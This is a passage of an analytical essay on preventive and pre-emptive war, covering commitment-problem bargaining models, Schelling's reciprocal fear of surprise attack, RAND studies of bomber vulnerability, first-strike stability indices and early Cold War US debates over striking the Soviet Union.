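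This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. This can happen even if neither state is greedy or mistaken and each fully understands the other's aims. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, the rising state would gain nothing by demanding them, and there would be no need for a war now. But both sides know that next year the declining state will prefer a poor settlement to a war it may well lose.

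### How large and how fast the shift must be

The outcome depends on how far the declining state's chances will fall and on the losses it would suffer in a war. In the table, d and p are both fixed at 0.9.

| Chance of winning later (p') | Cost of war (c) | War now | Waiting, at most | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0 | 1 | Wait |
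| 0.85 | 3 | 6 | 5.95 | Attack |
| 0.85 | 4 | 5 | 5.05 | Wait |

If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, it gains by attacking whenever c is below 8. If the chance will fall only to 0.85, c has to be below 3.5. Fearon's published inequality also gives 3.5 in the second case, but it gives 35 in the first because it leaves out that the rising state can't take more than the whole stake. The 3.5 is still surprisingly high for a loss of only five percentage points. It is that high because the rising state can offer very little to prevent an attack, since it can hand over this year's benefit but not next year's in advance.

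Whether the declining state attacks depends on how fast its chance of winning falls, as well as how far. In the case where c is 3 and the chance falls to 0.85, suppose it falls in two steps, to 0.875 next year and 0.85 the year after. War next year will still be worth 5.75 to the declining state, so the rising state will have to offer at least that much. Waiting is now worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 5.75 = 6.175 to the declining state, which is more than the 6 it would get by attacking. The total decline is the same as before, but because it is spread over two years, the rising state can offer enough each year to prevent war.

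In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) generalized this by showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus. The surplus is what remains of the stake after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. He also showed that the advantage of striking first can be treated as a sudden shift in power, since a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to attack.

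The result depends on how the cost of war is counted. Fearon treats it as a fixed sum, which becomes smaller relative to the value of the stake as states become more patient. If d is 0.99, the stake is worth 100, and a fall in the chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.85 justifies an attack unless the war costs 89 or more. Powell finds it more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fixed share of the stake. For very patient states, attacking then makes sense only if the fall in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share that survives, is greater than the share destroyed. If a war would destroy a fifth of the stake, the chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no fall is large enough.

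In Powell's version, the argument for striking first is much weaker once both sides have large nuclear arsenals, because a war would ruin most of what they were fighting over. This objection had less force in 1947, when Soviet forces threatened Western Europe but could hardly reach the American mainland.

### What the declining state is afraid of

In Fearon's model, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He gives the 1991 Gulf War as an example. On his reading, the United States fought to stop Iraq from controlling enough oil to extract concessions from countries that depended on it, though nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States.

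Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914 fits the model fairly well. Even if Russia had never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austrian and German leaders thought this might break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war while it was weak, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and Austria would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not claim that this caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so their fear of decline better explains why they accepted a high risk of war than why war broke out.

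A concession can also shift power itself, if what is conceded is militarily useful. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. In later work that Powell describes, Fearon found that rational states can avoid war over such territory if each small concession changes the military odds only slightly, because they can adjust step by step. The danger comes from places like a mountain pass or the Golan Heights, where a small transfer of land changes the odds a great deal.

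Powell also describes a motive for war that does not depend on broken promises. Fighting once may be cheaper than maintaining expensive forces forever to keep the peace. Suppose a state holds the whole stake, worth 10, but must spend 0.4 a year to deter its rival. If that spending has a present value of 4, peace is worth 6. If the state has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that costs 3 and permanently removes the threat, war is worth 6.5.

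All these calculations assume that victory is permanent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that a theory of why wars begin should also explain how they end, which the standard commitment problem does not. Most wars do not destroy the loser. If the loser can recover, the winner will again face a rising state whose promises it cannot trust, which is another form of the rebuilding problem from the inevitability calculation. The 9 − c in the example therefore overstates what most victories are worth. This does not refute the model, because a war that delays the threat by twenty years may still be worth fighting.

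### When nobody is sure that the rival is growing

The discussion so far has assumed that both states know the shift is coming. Often they don't, because the rival can hide the decision that its growth depends on. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) distinguishes power gained through ordinary economic growth from power gained through military investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. It argues that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro's earlier summary of the article, describes large, rapid shifts from economic growth as rare.

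Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails if everyone can see the investment. In the earlier example, where p is 0.9 and war costs each side 3, a rival that is not building anything can expect to keep 4 of the 10 units. If it openly starts a programme that would cut the other state's chance of winning to 0.5, the other state will attack and the rival will end up with −2, so it does better not to start. This works only if the threat to attack is believable, which in the example means that war must cost the threatening state less than 8. If war is known to cost that state more, it can't deter the programme even when it sees it clearly.

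Secrecy changes the result. If the rival could finish the programme before anyone noticed, it could take 8 of the 10 units from the following year, so it is strongly tempted to try. The other state knows this and has to act on suspicion. Attacking is worth 6 to it. Waiting is worth at most 2.8 if there is a programme, and at most 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 if there is not, so attacking is better whenever the probability of a secret programme is above one in nine. A state that put the probability at 20 per cent would attack even though it thought there was probably no programme.

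A state can therefore launch a preventive war against a rival that was not arming, even if no one reasoned badly. Debs and Monteiro likewise say that a state may strike without conclusive evidence. Their conclusion is more hopeful than Fearon's in one respect, because their state would often not need to fight if it could find out what the rival was doing. Fearon's declining state fights because it is certain about the future, so more information would not help it.

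The distinction matters in the American case because the Soviet bomb was a military investment, not a by-product of economic growth. A weapons programme is easier to deter than growth, since a government can hardly be expected to stop its economy from growing to reassure a neighbour. Washington expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually but did not know how far the work had progressed.

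### Did game theory lead von Neumann to preventive war?

All this theory came decades after von Neumann died, so it can't have influenced him. The popular explanation of his views relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a game devised in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND. In the story behind the name, the police question two prisoners in separate cells. Each will get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both will serve longer if they both confess than if they both stay silent. The two petrol stations that undercut each other are in the same position.

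In the nuclear version of the game, each state can wait or attack, and it ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is State A's ranking and the second is State B's.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to attack whether B waits (4 rather than 3) or attacks (2 rather than 1). The same is true of B, so both attack and end up worse off than if both had waited.

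The Los Angeles Times reported in a 1992 review of Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* that game theorists at RAND and Princeton had predicted in 1950 that the Soviet Union would bomb the United States as soon as it could. Field (2014) argues in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur* that von Neumann saw the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that immediate attack was the only defensible policy. Field thinks this reasoning was valid for rational players who care only about themselves, but he concludes that game theory is a poor guide to conflict because neither superpower attacked.

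The dates don't fit this story well. By Blair's account, von Neumann wanted to use atomic weapons against the Soviet Union soon after the defeat of Germany and Japan, some years before anyone devised the prisoner's dilemma. Field himself notes that the game does not appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. The game could have strengthened an opinion von Neumann already held, but there is no good evidence that it did. *Explaining the Long Peace*, Zagare's (2018) reply to Field, quotes Poundstone as saying it is unlikely that von Neumann or anyone else around 1950 explicitly thought of the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma.

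The game also fits the argument poorly. The case for preventive war depends on timing, but the table doesn't distinguish between attacking now and attacking later. The same choice is best for both states, whether they are rising or declining, so by this reasoning Stalin should have attacked too. Field accepts part of this, since he says that the case for striking first hardly depends on the military balance, but his argument then differs from the one Blair attributed to von Neumann.

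Zagare adds that moving first brings no advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. If A moves first and B can see A's move, B's best reply is to attack whatever A did, so A attacks and the result is the same mutual war. He infers that von Neumann's hurry can't have come from this game. This holds for the game as Zagare sets it up, but his version assumes that B can still hit back after A attacks. Someone who wanted to strike in 1947 would have replied that the point was to attack while the Soviet Union had no bombs to hit back with. The prisoner's dilemma leaves out whether an attack would disarm the victim, which was one of the main things people disagreed about in practice.

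The ranking of the outcomes matters even more. In the table, each state prefers a successful surprise attack to peace. Field says the game applies as long as there is "some possibility" of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate, but a possibility is not enough. Suppose peace is worth 0, a successful disarming attack is worth 10, and a failed one that brings retaliation is worth −100. Attacking a waiting rival is then better than peace only if the chance of success is above about 91 per cent. Below that, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too. Zagare notes that there are 78 games in which two players have two options each, so an analyst who picks this one is making a large claim about what the two governments wanted. Neither attacked, which suggests to me that the claim was wrong and is a much weaker reason to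 give up on game theory.

Poundstone thought that if von Neumann saw the conflict as a game at all, he more likely saw it as zero-sum, the kind of game he had studied since the 1920s. In such a game, a player should assume that the opponent will do whatever hurts most. Applied to the Soviet Union, this comes close to assuming that war is inevitable. If Moscow could ever deal the United States a crippling blow, it would, and q would be 1.

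Even then, whether a country should attack depends on estimates of the likely losses and the chance of success, which the theory does not supply. Suppose we score the outcome by how far ahead of the Soviet Union the United States ends up, and waiting would leave it 50 points behind. The United States should attack if that would leave it 50 points ahead, but wait if the attack would probably fail and leave it 60 points behind.

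Relative position is also a strange measure of the results of a nuclear war. Field describes a 1961 briefing at which General Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, said that if the war ended with "two Americans and one Russian, we win". Power would be correct in a zero-sum game, but most people would say that both countries had lost.

Von Neumann's reported remarks are much closer to the inevitability calculation. "Not a question of whether but when" amounts to setting q near 1. The 1944 book justifies weighting outcomes by their probabilities, but that reasoning applies to any risky choice, such as whether to insure a crop, and the book provides no figures for a war with the Soviet Union. An argument for attacking needed estimates of how likely the later war was, how much worse it would be, and whether the Soviet Union would recover from the early one. Von Neumann had strong opinions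 about the likelihood, but in his known remarks on preventive war he gave no figures for the other two.

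## The argument for striking before being struck

Two states can end up in a war neither wants even if neither expects its rival to grow stronger. If attacking first would destroy much of the other side's force, each government has a reason to attack as soon as it thinks the other may, and each knows the other has the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic analysis of this motive for pre-emption in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper he reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition).

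Schelling begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either thought gives him a reason to fire first.

### How afraid a state has to be

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to wait or attack. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one attacks, it gets −40, because its rival retaliates with its surviving weapons, and the rival gets −100. If both attack at once, each gets −70. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

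| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| **A attacks** | −40, −100 | −70, −70 |

If A thinks B will attack with probability p, waiting is worth −100p to A. Attacking is worth −40(1 − p) − 70p, or −40 − 30p. Attacking is better when 70p is greater than 40, which means p is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

Schelling expresses the same condition by comparing two mistakes. Attacking when B was going to wait lowers A's payoff by 40. Waiting when B was going to attack lowers it by 30, from −70 to −100. A should attack only if the odds that B will attack are better than 40 to 30.

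If both states put most of their weapons where an attack can't destroy them, the attacker will suffer nearly as much as the victim, and the payoffs become 0, −95, −98 and −100. Attacking needlessly now lowers A's payoff by 95, while waiting mistakenly lowers it by only 2, so the threshold rises to 95/97, or about 0.98. A would have to be almost certain an attack was coming to justify striking, and even then it would gain very little by going first.

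With either set of payoffs, a government that expects its rival to wait does best by waiting too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, which it is not in the prisoner's dilemma. But mutual attack is also an equilibrium, so the outcome depends on what each government expects of the other. Schelling assumes that two rational governments will choose peace if both can see that it is the best outcome for both. He admits that this is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, since one of them might then attack just to be safe.

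A crisis can lower the threshold even if the weapons don't change. A government losing a local war or facing revolts among its allies may expect continued restraint to be worth −30 instead of 0. The table shows how this affects the threshold for three illustrative kinds of force.

| Forces on both sides | Attack a waiting rival | Both attack | Threshold if restraint is worth 0 | Threshold if restraint is worth −30 |
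|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost defenceless | −10 | −55 | 0.18 | None; attacking is always better |
| Exposed | −40 | −70 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Survivable | −95 | −98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When two states' forces are almost defenceless, a crisis makes a surprise attack better than peace, and the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. A crisis barely changes the attacker's calculation if the forces can survive a first strike, so strategists treat survivable forces as the main source of crisis stability.

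### Whether fear feeds on itself

People often describe reciprocal fear as a spiral, in which A's fear makes B more dangerous and B's reaction makes A more afraid. Schelling wanted to know whether this could happen to two players who calculate correctly. He first considered having A add up an endless series of probabilities: that B simply wants to attack, that B thinks A wants to attack, that B thinks A thinks B wants to, and so on. He gave this up because no rule connects one term to the next, so a player would have to guess each one separately.

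He instead gave each player a fixed probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both players know both probabilities. In his main example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5, so a player does better by attacking if the other's chance of attacking is above 50 per cent. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally, neither chooses to attack, and the chance stays at 20 per cent. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacks as well. The probabilities therefore either stay where they started or jump to certain war, without climbing gradually from 20 per cent to 30 or 40.

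The spiral does appear if the players act out of fear. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and in turn makes the householder more afraid. Schelling showed that calm governments can behave the same way if their warning systems are imperfect. Their radar operators may mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber, and with the same equipment they can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will sensibly accept more false alarms. Since a false alarm may lead it to attack by mistake, its rival then has more to fear and accepts more false alarms too.

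Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 percentage points plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds all of it, no level short of certainty is stable. Schelling called this amplification a multiplier, a term from economics.

Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. If they are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems, they do best in Schelling's model with no warning systems. But neither can check how much evidence the other's commanders will demand before launching, so the agreement would be hard to enforce. Schelling instead suggested changes that the rival can see. A state may gain by reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its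 enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he can't afford his own.

The model takes the original chance of an attack as given. A shift in power could create that chance, because a state has good reason to worry that a declining rival is considering a preventive war.

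### Protecting the bombers

RAND had begun studying the vulnerability of American bombers several years before Schelling's paper. The Air Force wanted advice on where to base them, and Albert Wohlstetter led the work. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) examined the bomber force planned for 1956. The force would have about 1,600 medium jet bombers, including reconnaissance versions, and most would be kept at 30 bases in the United States in peacetime. They could reach targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away without refuelling, but the American bases were at least 3,300 nautical miles from the Soviet industrial heartland. The Air Force therefore planned to move them to about 70 overseas bases once war began.

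Wohlstetter and his colleagues estimated that a single mass attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers before they left the United States. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of them away and keep losses under 20 per cent, but many of the bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning. The bombers would be in even more danger overseas, where five sixths of the planned bases were within 100 miles of the sea and would get little warning. One 40-kiloton bomb could wreck 80 per cent or more of the aircraft standing in the open on a typical base.

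By 1955 the Soviet Union could probably have attacked with 120 bombs, although doing so would have used up much of its stockpile. The estimate describes what a well-planned attack could have done and is not evidence that Moscow was planning one.

Wohlstetter and colleagues preferred to operate the bombers from the United States and use the overseas bases only for refuelling. A bomber would spend two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory, so an attacker would probably find the base empty. Refuelling entirely in the air would have avoided these stops, but a campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would then have cost 3.2 times as much. At their home bases, the bombers needed more radar warning and a faster evacuation. RAND proposed that evacuation should start automatically when radar detected enough unidentified aircraft, with a threshold low enough to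 be reached perhaps two or three times a year. It also wanted the Air Force to separate the plan for leaving the bases from the plan for attacking. A false alarm would then waste fuel without launching an attack, which avoids much of the problem Schelling later found in warning systems.

The study judged a force by what it could do after a Soviet attack on it. Better defences for the overseas bases, for example, would have added 30 per cent to the cost of each bomber bought but cut the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 per cent. The Air Force did bring many bombers home and use its overseas bases mainly for refuelling. It is hard to say how much of this was due to RAND, since Wohlstetter and his colleagues noted in 1954 that official plans were already moving in that direction.

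Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning.

Wohlstetter (1958) took this argument to the public in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. He disputed the common belief that nuclear war had become nearly impossible because both sides had the bomb. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even a country with ten thousand nuclear missiles would be foolish to attack an enemy with only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood in separate, very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

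Surviving an attack was only one of the obstacles a retaliatory force faced. It also had to be affordable and safe in peacetime, and its commanders had to receive an order to retaliate after the attack. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy targets that might be in shelters. Wohlstetter thought that people who only compared the two sides' weapons missed most of these obstacles. In his example, a squadron of heavy bombers cost half a billion dollars over five years, including its tankers and other support, but a single $16 million missile might destroy it on the ground.

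He also opposed relying on the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They took time to fuel and would be close to Soviet forces, so they would probably not survive a surprise attack. They could still be useful in an American surprise attack, so Moscow might take them as a sign that Washington meant to strike first. He wrote that if each side could destroy the other's means of retaliation, the situation would resemble a Western gun duel, in which delay is extraordinarily risky.

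Wohlstetter was right about the conditions for deterrence but too pessimistic about Soviet missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. He also assumed that Soviet leaders might accept enormous losses, noting that their country had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. That recovery is weak evidence that the leaders would choose to risk such losses again. His argument was also convenient for the Air Force. *Air Force* magazine reprinted his article with an editorial against people who wanted to take money away from strategic bombers and missiles.

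Wohlstetter accepted that dispersing weapons and keeping them ready to launch made them more likely to survive an attack but also made accidental war more likely. He therefore praised the Air Force's "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a further order to attack. Missiles lacked this safeguard because nobody could reliably recall them after launch.

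### An index of first-strike stability

By the 1980s both superpowers had thousands of warheads on many kinds of missile, bomber and submarine, and it was hard to tell by looking at these forces how much either side would gain by striking first. In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, and David Thaler proposed a way to measure this advantage. They called the balance stable when neither superpower thought the state of the forces gave the other a motive to strike first in a crisis.

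The method uses a model of a nuclear exchange to estimate what each side would lose by striking first and by being struck first. In the usual version, a side's cost includes the damage it suffers and also, with a smaller or larger weight, the damage it fails to do to the enemy. The index is then

(C1/C2 for the United States) × (C1/C2 for the Soviet Union),

where C1 is the cost of striking first and C2 the cost of being struck first. An index of 1 means that neither side gains by going first, and an index near 0 means that going first is a great advantage. With the exposed forces in the earlier example, each ratio is 40/100 and the index is 0.16. With survivable forces, each ratio is 95/100 and the index is about 0.90.

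Multiplying the ratios can hide an imbalance between the two sides. An index of 0.16 may come from two ratios of 0.4, or from one of 0.16 and one of 1. In the second case, the side with the advantage gets −16 by attacking a waiting rival. If a simultaneous exchange is worth −58 to it, it should attack once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 0.28, compared with 0.57 when the advantage was equal. The index also leaves out the value of peace. A crisis that lowers the value of restraint from 0 to −30 cuts the threshold for exposed forces from 0.57 to 0.25 but doesn't change the index. The omission is reasonable in a tool for comparing forces, but a good score can't guarantee that a crisis will end peacefully.

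Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They also warned that cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, because stability depended more on the types of weapons and how each side based them than on the totals.

Schelling had shown how this could happen. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile, and the victim needs 100 survivors to retaliate effectively. If the victim starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs a little over 200. If the victim starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if the victim starts with 800, the attacker needs more than 2,400. Two equal forces are therefore safer from each other when both are large. But this assumes one warhead per missile. A missile with ten warheads could aim two at each of five enemy missiles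 and destroy 3.75 of them on average, so a first strike would be much easier if both sides had large, equal forces of such missiles.

Nationwide missile defences can also make striking first more attractive. A defence too weak to stop a full attack may still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) judged the existing balance robust but concluded that such defences generally eroded stability when they competed with the other side's offensive forces.

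Kent had reached a related result in the 1960s, when the Pentagon asked him to study ways of limiting the damage from a Soviet attack. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any damage-limiting system for less than it would cost the United States to build. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, this finding helped turn American policy towards a secure second-strike capability.

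### How often states pre-empt

In a 1995 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. He found that other motives also contributed to all three.

Reiter thought the political consequences of attacking first were an important reason for the low number of preemptive wars. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders expected Egypt and Syria to attack within hours. They decided against striking first, largely because they feared losing American support. In Schelling's model, a government that expects others to blame and abandon it has a lower payoff from attacking, so it needs more than a strong belief that war is coming to strike first.

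The count is good evidence against the idea that mutual fear commonly turns crises into wars. We can learn less from it about what a government does when it believes that an attack is imminent and that striking first would disarm the enemy. The 67 wars exclude crises that ended peacefully, so three in 67 is not the chance that such a government will attack. Most of these wars also involved armies that no opening blow could have destroyed. Nuclear forces may give the attacker a much larger advantage, but they also make failure much worse, so it is hard to say whether leaders who have them will be more or less willing to pre-empt.

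Reiter's result may offer little comfort, because one nuclear case could outweigh all the others. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a war that kills 100 million people has the same expected death toll as a war every year that kills 100,000. The absence of such a war so far doesn't rule out a risk this large or larger. If the yearly risk had been 1 per cent since the first Soviet test in 1949, there would have been about a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

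This objection justifies spending a good deal on preventing pre-emption, but it does not favour every measure that makes a surprise attack harder. Keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes may reduce the chance of a deliberate attack but increase the chance of an accidental one. Since both chances are small and hard to estimate, a government can't use the size of the possible disaster to decide which to reduce when doing so increases the other.

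### Whether hidden weapons can stay hidden

Survivable forces depend heavily on concealment, which some analysts think is becoming less reliable. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that more accurate weapons and better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to destroy. By their estimate, an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. As silos become less safe, states have to rely more on mobile launchers and submarines. Radar satellites can now image the ground at night and through cloud, drones can watch a road for hours, and software can search the images faster than people can.

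After finding a launcher, an attacker still has to keep track of it or fire from much closer. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, which may take it out of range of the explosion. The attacker also has to do this for nearly every launcher at the same time. The defender can move its launchers more often, hide them in tunnels, use decoys or jam the satellites.

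Better sensors therefore threaten small arsenals most. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. It has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying an arsenal of ten launchers, but only about a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying an arsenal of 100. The assumption of independence matters because a breakthrough in tracking could expose all the launchers at once, and successful jamming could protect them all.

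Submarines are harder to find because radar and light do not travel far through seawater. But researchers at the Australian National University, led by Roger Bradbury, judged in 2020 that advances in sensing would probably make the oceans transparent by the 2050s. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, particularly because it depends on how submarine builders respond.

Schelling considered the same possibility when missile submarines were new. He thought the United States had to search for ways to detect them, in case the Soviet Union found one first. He also thought the work would help American submarines hide. But he thought Americans should hope the search failed. If Soviet submarines were safe, Soviet leaders would have less reason to fear an American first strike and less reason to launch their own.

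Even before anyone can find its launchers, a government that suspects they have become visible may order them to fire as soon as its warning system reports an attack. This would keep the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but it would leave the government only a few minutes to discover that a warning was false.

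## What governments did when they could strike first

The United States did not start a preventive war during its nuclear monopoly or soon afterwards, which suggests that a closing window is not enough to cause one. American officials discussed the idea seriously, but they also had to judge whether an attack would work, how the Soviet Union would retaliate, and what would follow a victory. Later governments faced the same questions about nuclear programmes in China, Iraq and Iran, and bombed those in Iraq and Iran but not the one in China.

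### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In October 1948 the US secretary of defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what their planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the opening phase of a war plan called Trojan, in which bombers would attack 70 Soviet urban areas over about thirty days. Trojan was a plan for responding to Soviet aggression, but a preventive war would have relied on the same bombers and bombs.

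The committee estimated that the attacks could kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, and oil refining would suffer especially. But the Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country. Most Soviet citizens would see the bombing as proof of what their leaders had told them about foreign powers, and would be more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, although shortages of fuel and equipment would weaken them later.

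These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. In mid-1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers modified to carry atomic bombs. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

Harmon and colleagues also expected the industrial damage to be temporary unless further attacks followed. If Soviet industry lost 35 per cent of its capacity and then grew by 10 per cent a year, it would recover in about four and a half years. To remove the threat for longer, the United States would have had to keep bombing or occupy the country, by which time Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Western Europe.

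The committee still wanted the Air Force to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. It thought using them early in a war would bring great advantages, since nothing else could damage the Soviet war effort so quickly. That is a good argument for an atomic offensive after a Soviet attack, but a much weaker one for starting the war.

American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the next month.

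### Officials who wanted to strike first

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, argues that American planners in these years thought mainly about winning a war rather than deterring one, and that many saw preventive war as a natural extension of this thinking. His best evidence is the official evaluation of the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The evaluation board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported in December 1947 that the United States had to revise its traditional idea of aggression and that its forces should be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage.

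The Joint Chiefs bracketed these paragraphs when they sent the report to President Truman, and told him that such a change was a political decision for him to make. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal explained in a covering letter that the board wanted a law redefining aggression and "incipient attack". The law would make it the president's duty, after consulting his cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack on the United States.

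Gentile treats the proposal as a step towards preventive war, but striking to stop an attack that is already beginning is pre-emption. Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held a view much closer to preventive war. He had written after Japan's defeat that an enemy commits an overt act of war by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By this definition, the United States could strike a hostile state that was arming itself years before any danger was imminent and still call it self-defence.

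The argument became public after the Korean War began in June 1950. In August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that Americans should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post until the following year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland. Soon after the Boston speech, Anderson told an interviewer that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and the Air Force chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from command.

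Time's *Background For War* (1950) answered Anderson's boast by arguing that by "nests" he must have meant factories, and that bombing them would not destroy bombs the Soviet Union had already made and hidden. It guessed that there were 10 to 60 such bombs. Later estimates suggest about five, so the article probably overstated how much retaliation was possible, but an American president could not have known this either.

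Time magazine called preventive war in 1950 "military nonsense". It expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic blows. The United States would then have to bomb its own allies' cities, invade the continent while facing atomic bombs, or leave it under Soviet control. Time thought the United States would have a better chance in 1953, despite a smaller lead in bombs, provided that 60 good European and American divisions were defending Western Europe by then. If that was right, waiting had an advantage for the United States as well as a drawback, because the West's ability to defend Western Europe was growing along with the Soviet arsenal.

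### Truman's and Eisenhower's answers

The Truman administration had already considered the question in secret. In April 1950 a group under Paul Nitze, a State Department official, completed *NSC 68*, a National Security Council review of policy after the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China. *NSC 68* predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise atomic attack heavy enough to endanger the survival of the United States, unless American forces and defences became much stronger. It treated a Soviet stockpile of 200 bombs as the critical threshold and predicted that Moscow would reach it in mid-1954, which is close to later estimates. The paper was also meant to alarm its readers. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, according to *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* in Air & Space Forces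 Magazine.

Despite this alarm, Nitze's group rejected preventive war. They doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union ask for peace terms, even if it destroyed every planned target, or that it would stop Soviet forces from occupying Western Europe. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that responsibility for one would be morally corrosive. But they accepted pre-emption, and wanted American forces to strike with full weight as soon as the enemy attacked and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered".

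On 8 September 1953, a few weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first partly thermonuclear bomb, President Dwight Eisenhower sent a memorandum to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He feared that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would eventually drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

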